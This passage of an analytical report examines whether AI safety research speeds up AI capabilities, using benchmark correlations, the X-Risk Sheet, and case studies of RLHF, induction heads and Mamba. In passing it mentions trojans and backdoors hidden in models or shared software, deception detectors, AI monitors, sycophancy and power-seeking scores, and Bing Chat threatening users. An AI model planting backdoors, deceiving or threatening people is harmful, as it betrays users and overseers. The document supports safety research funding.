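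A funder also can't estimate the combined gain from several projects by multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, and the product of the gains was 21.7, but the improvements together produced a gain of only 7.9. A technique that is equivalent to 3.2 times the compute by itself may therefore add much less for a developer who already uses similar ones.

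The measure leaves out the compute needed to run the model. In one method, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model chooses the best. This had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. Outsiders also lack much of the information they would need to apply the measure to models already in use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which uses the measure to separate advances that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute, notes that developers often don't publish detailed training information.

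### Adoption and citations

Both the comparison of two copies and the compute-equivalent gain show what a technique can do for a model, but not whether any developer has used it. To find that out, someone has to trace the research into later work. They can collect the capabilities papers that cite a safety paper, read the sentences that cite it, and look for its method in published code and model descriptions. Suppose 40 capabilities papers cite a safety paper. Thirty-four mention it in passing, five cite it as the source of an idea, and one builds its method into a model that people use. The citation count is 40, but only one of those papers is a clear case of adoption, and five are weaker signs of influence.

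Measuring adoption takes at least months and often years, and the answer can change as a design that grew out of safety work gains or loses users. A fair comparison also needs a control group of ordinary machine learning papers of the same age and prominence. If those papers lead to adoption just as often, safety research isn't unusually prone to spillover.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that 5% of them account for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers could map the links between safety and capabilities papers in the same way. If those links were equally concentrated, a random sample of a few dozen safety papers could easily miss most of the spillover.

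*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examines the opposite direction, scoring safety papers by how much they depend on advances in capabilities. Papers that depended on the most advanced models made up 2.7% of the whole set but 7.3% of the most cited quarter. Counting links between the two fields can therefore mislead, since a prominent safety paper may have many links to capabilities work because it used the newest models, even if it didn't help anyone build them.

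Citations also miss what companies do in private. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that AI companies almost instantly use any better way of making a system do what people want, to release products faster and to build tools for their own developers. It offers no data, but the claim is plausible, and an engineer who improves an internal tool has no reason to cite anyone. A search that finds no adoption can show, at most, that there was no public adoption. To score a forecast properly, the funder would need developers to answer questions about what they use.

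### Counterfactual acceleration

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* also says that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning that they bring powerful AI closer. Even proof that an advance was adopted quickly doesn't show that it had this effect, because another group may have been about to publish the same idea.

Analysts have to estimate how much a technique accelerated AI capabilities, because no dataset measures this directly. The estimate depends on how many months of ordinary progress the technique is worth and how many months later someone else would have found it.

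Compute-equivalent gain gives a rough value for the first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 3.2-fold increase takes about ten months. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Together the two trends multiply to roughly tenfold a year, which shortens the time to six months. However, Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the gain from algorithms appeared only because compute was growing. The two trends may therefore not be separate, so the right figure is uncertain even without considering rival researchers.

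The second quantity is harder to estimate. The best evidence is a paper from another group that reached the same idea independently. If that paper appeared three months later, the acceleration was probably at most three months, however useful the technique. If a company was already using the idea in secret, the research may not have accelerated that company at all. Without an independent paper, an analyst can only ask specialists who was working on similar problems and how close they were. Their answers are opinions, so a range such as "one to six months" reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

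The table orders the five measures by when each first becomes usable. Capabilities correlation comes first because a project may use an existing benchmark, whose correlation may be available before the project starts.

| Measure | Earliest availability | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities correlation | Once the safety benchmark exists | Scores for dozens of models on safety and capabilities benchmarks | The effect of any particular technique |
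| Same model with and without the technique | Once the technique runs | Two copies of a model that are otherwise alike | Larger models, new combinations and later uses |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Once the comparison above exists for a suitable family of models | Results at several levels of training compute | Running costs, and gains on other tests or at other sizes |
| Adoption and citations | Months to years after publication | Later papers, public code and developers' answers | Private use, and what would have happened anyway |
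| Counterfactual acceleration | Usually years after publication, and only as an estimate | The size of the gain, evidence of adoption and a judgement about rival researchers | Certainty, because nobody can observe the alternative history |

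## Judging a method by its structure

Most of these measures need results that a new project can't supply. A funder reading a 300-word proposal has only a description of what the method should do. Structural heuristics are rules for estimating spillover from such a description. They take minutes to apply, so a reviewer can use them on every proposal before anyone has written any code.

### What developers already optimize

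The main rule is to expect spillover if a method improves something that AI developers already try to improve, such as accuracy, user satisfaction or efficiency.

This is partly because some of these goals reward general capability directly. When people choose between two summaries or two pieces of code, they usually prefer the more competent one, so a model that learns from their choices becomes more competent. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that human feedback also improves search, advertising and translation systems. They suggest that safety researchers instead model lasting human values, such as pleasure and friendship, and learning that people value friendship won't help a model write better code.

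Developers' habits also affect whether a safety method advances capabilities. A company that measures accuracy every day will soon notice a method that raises it, and already has the staff and software to use the method in its next model. If a technique for finding hidden flaws suggested a better way to train models, the company might take years to notice.

However, the rule is better at predicting whether developers will use a method than how much sooner a capability will arrive, because rivals are usually pursuing the same popular goals. Consider two invented projects, each with a 0.3 chance of working. One trains models on user preferences. If it works, there is a 0.9 chance that it can improve capabilities and a 0.8 chance that a developer then uses it, but rivals are only a month behind. Its average acceleration is

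0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 month = 0.22 months.

The other project studies an obscure property of neural networks. The corresponding chances are only 0.1 and 0.5, but nobody else would have found the result for another year:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 12 months = 0.18 months.

The rule correctly picks out the first project as the likelier source of spillover, yet the average acceleration is almost the same.

### Other signs in a proposal

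A reviewer can also look at whether a project deals with what a model knows or with how it tends to behave. A model has to understand a lot about people to recognize that a lie would hurt someone, and more capable models usually understand more. Whether it then tells the lie depends on its tendencies. Ren and colleagues mention sociopaths, who can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally. By this reasoning, work on moral knowledge should advance capabilities more than work on moral behaviour.

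Spillover also seems less likely when a method only confirms what its users already know. An inspector who checks how much compute a company used learns whether the company told the truth, but not how to train a better model. By contrast, an experiment that reveals why a model fails at long calculations could help anyone who wants to fix the failure.

A method is also less likely to advance capabilities if its aim is narrow. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a method that searches a neural network for trojans, which are hidden triggers that make the network misbehave. They think this method is unlikely to improve general capabilities because the mathematical problem it solves is so specific to trojans. By contrast, developers could apply a theory of how networks store concepts to almost any part of a model.

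Finally, developers have little reason to adopt a method for capabilities if it usually makes models perform worse. In a 2022 forum post on open problems in AI safety, Hendrycks and a co-author expect methods that keep models from gaining more power than they need to reduce performance, because such models have fewer options. But the loss of performance that limits spillover also limits the benefit to safety. The criticisms they list, not all of which they share, include that no army would want such a model without international coordination.

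These rules can conflict. A detector for deception inside a language model deals with behaviour and has a single purpose, which suggests little spillover. But building it means discovering new facts about the model, and using it need not make the model worse, which suggests more. The rules have no weights, so a reviewer who likes the project can rely on the two reassuring ones. Choosing weights before reading proposals would at least prevent that.

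### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned several of these rules into a questionnaire for researchers called the X-Risk Sheet. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Six of the sheet's fifteen questions, numbers 9 to 14, concern the balance between safety and capabilities.

They filled in the sheet for five papers. One introduced a form of adversarial training, in which an attacker keeps making tiny changes to images during training and the classifier learns to withstand them. Their answers for that paper, slightly shortened, were as follows.

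| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| 9. How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It makes classifiers harder to attack, but lowers their accuracy on ordinary images and makes training much more expensive. |
| 10. How might it speed up general capabilities or the onset of existential risks? | This method reduces capabilities, but other research on adversarial training has improved language models. |
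| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | No |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or carrying out clear instructions? | No |
| 13. Do general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do the task? | No |
| 14. Does it improve safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities? | No |

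A "yes" to any of the last four questions is some evidence of spillover, but Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer is decisive. Question 13 relies on an analogy between people and AI systems. If more intelligent people are better at a task, more capable models may well be better at it too. The analogy is less useful for tasks that nearly everyone does well, such as recognizing a photograph after someone has changed a few pixels.

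An earlier question, number 8, is whether the work trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic value. Adversarial training does. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat this as a warning that developers may drop the method under competitive pressure, and they note that most real image classifiers don't use it and that many researchers are trying to reduce the tradeoff. If those researchers succeed, more developers may adopt the method, but forecasters will have one less reason to expect little spillover.

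By contrast, a project to train a chatbot on user preferences would probably get a "yes" to question 11, because summarizing texts and answering questions are ordinary capabilities tasks. It would probably also get a "yes" to question 12, whose full list includes helpfulness. Those answers seem right, but they aren't a successful forecast, because the sheet dates from 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika could already cite work that trained language models this way.

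The yes-or-no questions also leave more room for judgement than they seem to. Another of the five papers presents a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, and Hendrycks and Mazeika answered as members of the team that wrote it. The team had modified a popular software library so that a language model could generate text more efficiently, which sped up their experiments. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged in the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Efficiency is on the list in question 12, but they answered "no" because other tools already offered similar speedups.

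That is a sensible argument about counterfactual acceleration, but question 12 is only about whether the work helps. A stricter reviewer would have answered "yes" and put the argument about other tools in the comments. Funders who want to compare sheets from different applicants should therefore ask for the two judgements separately, preferably from someone outside the project.

### A test on safety benchmarks

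The largest body of evidence on this kind of reasoning comes from Ren and colleagues. For most areas of safety research, they collected verbal arguments for and against working on the area, then measured how strongly scores on its benchmarks correlate with models' general capabilities.

Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand attacks, shows why it is hard to judge a method by its structure. One could argue that robustness has little to do with intelligence, since a person who is more resistant to poison isn't any cleverer. One could also argue that a robust model has to cope with unfamiliar situations, which is the essence of intelligence. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither predicts the results, which differ between two measures of robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, correlated at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy.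 Resistance to PGD, an attack that calculates small changes to an image, correlated with it at −41.8%.

Benchmarks for other areas varied just as much. The table gives some results for chat models. For the two calibration measures, the number shown is the correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test.

| Benchmark or measure | What earns a good score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is right or wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
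| MACHIAVELLI | Doing little harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer when many people believe a false one | 81.2% |
| Brier score | Being accurate, with confidence that matches accuracy | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on a stereotype when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
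| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Finding the answer in the text | 76.8% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that it is "difficult to predict ahead of time" which benchmarks are independent of general capabilities, and that researchers should measure the correlation instead. They suggest the distinction between knowledge and tendencies based on the first three rows, but immediately warn that intuitive distinctions of this sort, especially untested ones, "should never be relied upon or taken seriously".

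The correlations of MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy scores with capability are described as low, which is a little misleading. The correlation of −66.8% for sycophancy means that more capable models were usually more sycophantic, so capability predicts the score quite well. This is still good news for safety researchers in one respect, because nobody can improve such a score just by building a bigger model of the same kind.

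### What the results refute

These results show that judging a research area by its name is a mistake. Benchmarks in "machine ethics" have correlations with capabilities ranging from −66.8% to 82.2%, and "bias" includes both halves of BBQ. Any argument about either area as a whole would have been wrong about some of its benchmarks.

The rules do better when a reviewer applies them to what a model has to do for a good score. The two calibration measures are the clearest case. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score into two parts. If *c* is the model's confidence in an answer and *a* is how often it is right when it has that confidence, then

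Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

and lower is better. The first part is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS error in the table. The second part depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Anyone who applied the main rule to this formula could have predicted that the Brier score would favour more accurate models, without testing a single one.

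Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they scored models' judgements of AI agents' records in several ways. Scores that gave credit for catching unsafe records correlated at 0.71 and 0.76 with general knowledge, compared with 0.16 for the share of harmless records judged safe. The researchers say this follows from the definitions, because a model needs some understanding to spot a danger but can get full marks on the last score by calling everything safe. Across their first nine models, however, the last score's correlation was much higher, which would have seemed to refute a prediction that later held up.

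TruthfulQA is harder to classify. Its 817 questions target a tendency to repeat popular errors, but a model scores by picking the true answer, which takes knowledge. Ren and colleagues consider the objection that base models, which haven't yet had chat training, may repeat the errors in their training data, so greater capability shouldn't help them much. The correlation between capability and score for base models was still 69.7%. The main rule classifies this case correctly, because the score measures accuracy. The distinction between knowledge and tendencies gives no clear answer until someone decides which of the two the questions test.

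A correct judgement can also go out of date. ImageNet-A is a fixed collection, and so is ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think both may once have measured something separate from general capabilities. By 2024, more capable models scored higher on both.

Ren and colleagues made one prediction of this kind themselves. They left out the verbal arguments about research on weapons knowledge because that research restricts specific capabilities, "so it obviously has a negative correlation" with general ones. On their benchmark, a model gets a lower safety score the more it knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The correlations between these scores and general capabilities were −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0%, respectively. This correct prediction suggests that they judge reasoning in advance too harshly.

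Most of these explanations were made with hindsight. The 2022 post by Hendrycks and a co-author is a better test, because it appeared two years before the measurements. They expected more capable models to understand morality better, and ETHICS later showed a correlation with capability of 82.2%. They expected aversion to power to weaken as models improved, because seeking power would work better for them. The power-seeking part of MACHIAVELLI showed a correlation of −46.1%. They saw little evidence that capability makes models more honest, and thought it might make them less so. The closest measure, sycophancy, showed a correlation of −66.8%.

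All three judgements got the direction right, which is encouraging, but three is a small sample. Hendrycks also worked on the later study, and someone else might match the predictions to different benchmarks.

The post also shows why these correlations are an incomplete test. For each area, Hendrycks and his co-author separately discuss how far progress in general capabilities would help with the safety problem and how far progress on the safety problem would help general capabilities. A capabilities correlation is evidence about the first effect, but spillover is the second. They expected capable models to be better at moral decisions but thought work on such decisions could easily avoid spillover, and the 82.2% correlation for ETHICS is consistent with both views. To avoid spillover, researchers would have to avoid training on users' preferences about tasks, and use a model's existing ability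 to predict consequences instead of building a better one.

The results therefore refute loose arguments about whole research areas, but leave the rules about methods largely untested. To test the rules, reviewers could sort 50 proposed methods by expected spillover, using only their descriptions. Other researchers would then compare the same models with and without each method. Until someone does this, a reviewer can reasonably use the rules to decide which proposals need a closer look, but not to estimate a precise probability of spillover.

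### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues used similar reasoning to judge which safety research rival states could share. Besides the two effects on capabilities, they considered whether joint work might expose sensitive information or let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rated research on verification mechanisms and protocols as easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They based these ratings on argument rather than data on past projects.

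Verification mechanisms let one party check another's claims about an AI system. Bucknall and colleagues expect most of them to reveal little that could improve a model, because they confirm something that at least one side already knows. For example, verification can check a company's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset, but it doesn't involve discovering which data the company used, which a competitor could learn from. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the visitors will be able to see.

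Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, is an exception. Despite its name, it can do more than confirm what people already know. Some of its methods, such as model checking, can uncover properties that the developers didn't know about. A developer who learns that a system fails under certain conditions can repair it and end up with a more capable system. If two rivals do the work together, one may also learn something useful about the other's technology.

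Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what all the parties know, so Bucknall and colleagues see little risk that they would advance capabilities or give one side an advantage. Their main concern is that states and companies may use the process to promote their own interests.

A safety device can also be safe to share because it is simple. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do this partly because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

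Infrastructure is riskier because people can also use shared software or computing clusters for capabilities work. Evaluations are also riskier, because elicitation techniques could improve a rival's systems. A good test of a dangerous ability could help someone trying to build a model with that ability by showing whether they were making progress, and a difficult benchmark may become a target for developers.

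The four ratings are too coarse for decisions about single projects. Bucknall and colleagues themselves think that rivals could share software for running evaluations, or test systems that monitor AI models, without the same risks as joint evaluations of the models. But verification can involve sending inspectors into a data centre, where they might learn about its hardware and security.

Someone who cares only about spillover should also separate spillover from the other risks. Shared infrastructure may advance the frontier only slightly, so a funder with no foreign partner can worry less about shared infrastructure than its overall rating suggests.

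### Uses that nobody foresaw

A reviewer can apply these rules only to uses that somebody has thought of. Adversarial training shows how much this can leave out. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered "no" to all four yes-or-no questions about spillover on their sheet, which is fair for image classifiers. But other researchers applied adversarial training to language models and improved the models' overall performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika left this out of those four answers because it wasn't part of the paper, and they considered it a one-off gain with little room for more. A forecast of whether a project will cause spillover has to count such gains, even when other researchers make them.

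Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since put evaluators' instruction to "think step by step" into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A reviewer who classified the instruction as a measurement technique would have been right about its use in evaluations but would have missed the spillover into capabilities.

Work on honesty might have a similar side effect. Hendrycks and his co-author warn that a lie detector could uncover knowledge a model doesn't normally show, which developers might use to get more advanced behaviour out of it. They suggest studying the model's concept of truth instead of searching for what it knows. Designers of new language models have already made unplanned use of interpretability research, drawing on studies of how existing models work. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes those designs as unlikely to speed up AI much,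 but as a sign that better understanding can lead to more capable systems.

The best defence against this problem is Question 10 on the X-Risk Sheet, which is about how the work might speed up capabilities. But the answer depends on the imagination of the person who fills it in. For a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote only "N/A". People who build large models would probably think of more uses for the research than a safety team, and they have less reason to play them down.

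Applicants also choose the words that reviewers judge. Ren and colleagues note that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grant-makers. If a funder says it prefers work on models' tendencies to work on their knowledge, applicants can rewrite "a model that gives more correct answers" as "a model that is less inclined to mislead". The funder can guard against this by asking for the formula for the main safety metric and the planned training data, which are harder to disguise than a statement of purpose.

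Even with that information, a reviewer who can't think of a way the method could advance capabilities shouldn't put the chance of spillover at zero. The estimate should be higher for a discovery about how all language models work than for a detector of one kind of hidden trigger, because far more people could find a use for the discovery. The reviewer can't work out how much higher from the rules, but the history of earlier safety techniques gives some idea.

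## Past safety techniques as a guide to new ones

Reference-class forecasting uses that history to estimate how likely an outcome is. The forecaster picks past cases that resemble the new one, works out how often the outcome occurred among them, and adjusts that rate for whatever is different this time. Suppose a couple expect to renovate their kitchen in six weeks, but eight of ten neighbours with similar kitchens took more than ten weeks. The neighbours' experience is probably a better starting point than the couple's plan, even though nobody can yet say what will go wrong.

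With few cases, the raw rate is often too extreme. If none of three past projects caused spillover, the chance for the next one still isn't zero. A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* of *n* cases had the outcome, then

estimate = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If three past safety techniques produced no spillover into capabilities, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20% chance that the next one will. With 30 such cases, the chance falls to about 3%. The rule treats every possible rate of spillover as equally likely before the forecaster has seen any cases, which probably overstates the risk, but it shows how little three cases can establish.

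The last step is to adjust the starting estimate for the method at hand. A forecaster might lower 20% to 10% for a method that makes models slower, or raise it to 40% for a team inside a company that trains leading models. Large adjustments defeat the purpose of starting from past techniques, because the forecaster is then back to judging the method by its structure.

### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

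RLHF is the most commonly cited case. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents by showing people pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour and asking which was better. A separate neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent then trained until that network gave it high scores. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

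In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw RLHF as a first step toward more ambitious schemes in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. Those schemes also depend on training a model with expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical.

The team planned from the start to use RLHF on language models. Christiano hoped to finish a first version by mid-2018, but a 2017 prototype using the older LSTM design didn't look good enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up paper made the method seem ready for products, and some of the team then began working to include it in them.

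That work led to InstructGPT in January 2022. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### The argument over ten billion dollars

Christiano published a defence of this work that same month, arguing that RLHF had made little difference to what companies could earn, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and cruder tricks can fix many obvious problems. He also thought others would have developed RLHF anyway once models became valuable enough. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

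He also argued that some of the acceleration cancels itself out. If nobody had used RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, so investment would have grown more slowly at first and then faster once they discovered their mistake.

A critic replied below the post that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also doubted that others were about to do the same, because the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI, so its system was hardly an independent discovery.

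Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that the public hadn't noticed. ChatGPT was also easy for anyone to use, and OpenAI had trained it for conversation. He expected that a chatbot trained on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF, would have caused much the same excitement.

The two then found they disagreed less about the money than they had thought. The critic estimated total investment in AI for 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

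Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole caused an acceleration of one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, expecting more of the new money to go directly into building the most advanced systems and seeing some chance that the race would have much larger effects. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano's figures imply that RLHF accounted for only a small part of one to four weeks.

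A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing Chat insulted and threatened some of its users, and another forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic concluded that the alternative to RLHF didn't produce a product anyone could sell. But Bing Chat also repeated itself a lot, and two earlier models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. A fair comparison of the two methods would need the same model and equally good data for both.

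Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is more convincing than his claim that it mattered little. The method is fairly simple, and he could name a colleague at OpenAI whose team would probably have built something as good. But he accepts that his team did it earlier than others would have, and neither side offered evidence to show whether others would have taken three more months or three more years.

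### What a forecaster could have known in 2017

A careful forecaster in 2017 could have seen that RLHF was unusually general, because it works on any task where people can tell a better result from a worse one, including most things a company might sell. The team's plan to try it on language models was another warning sign. Anyone applying the rule about what developers already optimize should have assigned a high probability to developers using RLHF if it worked.

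Whether it would work soon was much less clear. Most specialists were sceptical, the first prototype on language models was disappointing, and no language model was yet good enough to support a popular product. Even Christiano's plans for the first language-model projects were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

The time horizon would have mattered too. A five-year forecast made in June 2017, when the first paper appeared, would have ended in June 2022, a few months after InstructGPT and a few months before ChatGPT. By then the technique had proved useful, but the race among AI companies that followed ChatGPT had not begun.

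Hardly anyone predicted the size of that last effect, even with far better information. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman says he was confused by the reaction to ChatGPT, thought the step from GPT-3 "should have been predictable", and wanted to work out why he had misjudged it. He says OpenAI kept urging outside developers to build a chat product, but they wouldn't quite do it. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had long banned most interesting uses of chatbots, which may be part of the reason.

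Christiano's critic claims to have foreseen this, and recalled arguing for about two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. By the critic's account, Christiano replied that if this were true, people working on capabilities would already be using RLHF. That argument would have misled a forecaster here, though it is often sensible. Few companies had tried to turn language models into mass-market products, so their lack of interest in RLHF was weak evidence about its value.

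### Induction heads and a new kind of network

The route from interpretability research to capabilities was less direct. In 2022, Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears on the first page and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely to be the next word.

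Other researchers were trying to replace attention, the mechanism that induction heads belong to. Attention compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead carries a fixed-size memory from one word to the next, so it needs much less computation for long texts. But these models were worse at language, and nobody was sure why.

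Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used research on induction heads to investigate what state space models lacked compared with attention. They gave small networks a string of 30 symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appeared again at the end, the network had to produce the symbol that had followed it the first time. Networks with attention solved this task perfectly, while two existing state space designs mostly failed. Together with a similar test, this suggested that the state space designs lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare symbols across the text.

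Fu and colleagues then built a layer, H3, to supply both. One part stores the most recent symbols, and another can retain a symbol for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies their outputs by signals from the input, which makes it possible to compare symbols. The table gives its results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The perplexity figures come from models with about 125 million parameters.

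| Design | Marker task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space design | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier design | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Attention (the transformer) | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | Not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | Not reported | 19.6 |

H3 alone closed most of the gap with the transformer, and H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by a full point. However, Gated State Spaces with the same two attention layers did almost as well as the H3 hybrid, although it had failed the marker task without them. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, which doesn't require any knowledge of induction heads.

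The hybrid version also worked at larger sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters, and generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. In 2023, Hyena kept H3's overall layout but replaced its main state space layer.

These papers worried some safety researchers. Lawrence Chan, who had discussed the risks of publishing interpretability research with Marius Hobbhahn partly because of H3, thought the papers shouldn't change anyone's mind much. In 2023 he wrote that earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew, none had led to a real advance, and certainly not one that kept working as models grew. He added that because so few advances last, each new case is weak evidence, but a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

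### Whether it lasted

The next step was *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023), which argued that earlier state space models failed at language because they treated every word in the same way. Gu and Dao let each word affect what the model keeps in memory and what it forgets. They based this idea on two test tasks, including the induction heads task. They built their network by merging the H3 design, which Dao had also worked on, with a standard part of the transformer.

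A Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as a transformer of the same size. It could also solve the induction heads task on texts of more than a million symbols.

Large developers have since adopted Mamba. IBM's Granite and Nvidia's Nemotron models contain Mamba layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites three Nemotron models from 2025 that combine Mamba with a transformer, and *HydraHead* (2026) cites a fourth, Nemotron 3 Super, from 2026.

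The Chinese models Qwen and Kimi and the open research model Olmo Hybrid are at best more distantly related to Mamba. They use a newer design called Gated DeltaNet, which comes from a separate line of research on forms of attention that need less computation, although the paper that introduced it presents it as an improvement on Mamba's successor, Mamba-2.

So the research that grew out of induction heads did reach models that people use. Chan's statement was reasonable in 2023, but a funder who relied on it to resolve a forecast would have recorded "no spillover" for a case that now looks like a "yes".

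The induction heads task gave researchers a quick way to see what their models lacked, which may have saved them months, but someone would very likely have built something like Mamba without it. Gu had been improving state space models for years before the work on induction heads appeared. Recurrent networks, which also carry a memory from word to word, had long used gates to control what they keep, and Gu and Dao acknowledge the connection. Other groups were developing rival designs, such as RWKV and RetNet, at the same time.

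*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives interpretability more credit for improving models. Potts says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, and he adds older cases from outside AI safety. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier responds to, and used it to build the best ImageNet classifier of its day. Potts also argues that making models bigger can't always replace such improvements. He says careful study of how transformers keep track of word order helped make today's very long inputs possible, and that a larger model using the old method wouldn't have been enough. However, he could not name a comparable success for safety.

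Researchers have also begun to use interpretability during training. "Persona Vectors" (2025), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding such a pattern during training could keep a model from acquiring the trait, with little loss on a test of general knowledge. A developer could try the same approach to improve capabilities rather than safety, using a pattern that accompanies careful reasoning. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether any of them do this.

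### Four shorter cases

Research on scaling laws also began in a safety team. These laws describe how a model's errors shrink as developers add data, parameters and compute. In OpenAI's best-known version, from 2020, the error measure is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces it by about 11%. A company that knows this can predict roughly how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it.

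Dario Amodei, who led that team and later co-founded Anthropic, said in a conversation with his co-founders that the team scaled up language models because the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Another founder added that the team wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take safety seriously. If Amodei is right, the dispute about ChatGPT leaves out a large part of RLHF's effect, because the wish to test RLHF as a safety technique helped bring about GPT-3, and ChatGPT would not have existed without GPT-3.

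But scaling up was a deliberate attempt to build more capable models, even if the motive was safety. Whether it counts as spillover depends on whether the forecaster classifies research by the team's purpose or the project's.

No large developer is known to have used anomaly detection to make models generally more capable. Adversarial training improved some language models, but the gains seem to have been modest and hard to repeat.

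The most recent case is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block those that would help someone make weapons. In a version that Anthropic described in early 2025, they increased the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They did not add to the main model's abilities.

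### One project, two base rates

A case counts as spillover in the table if at least one large developer used the research, or something built on it, to improve general-purpose models.

| Research | What researchers wanted or expected | What happened | Spillover? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A first step towards better human oversight, which many specialists thought impractical | Developers used it in InstructGPT and ChatGPT | Yes | Very sure that they used it, unsure how much it accelerated AI |
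| Induction heads | An explanation of how transformers learn from context | The work influenced H3, Hyena and Mamba, and Mamba layers are now in Granite and Nemotron | Yes | Fairly sure of the influence, very unsure of the acceleration |
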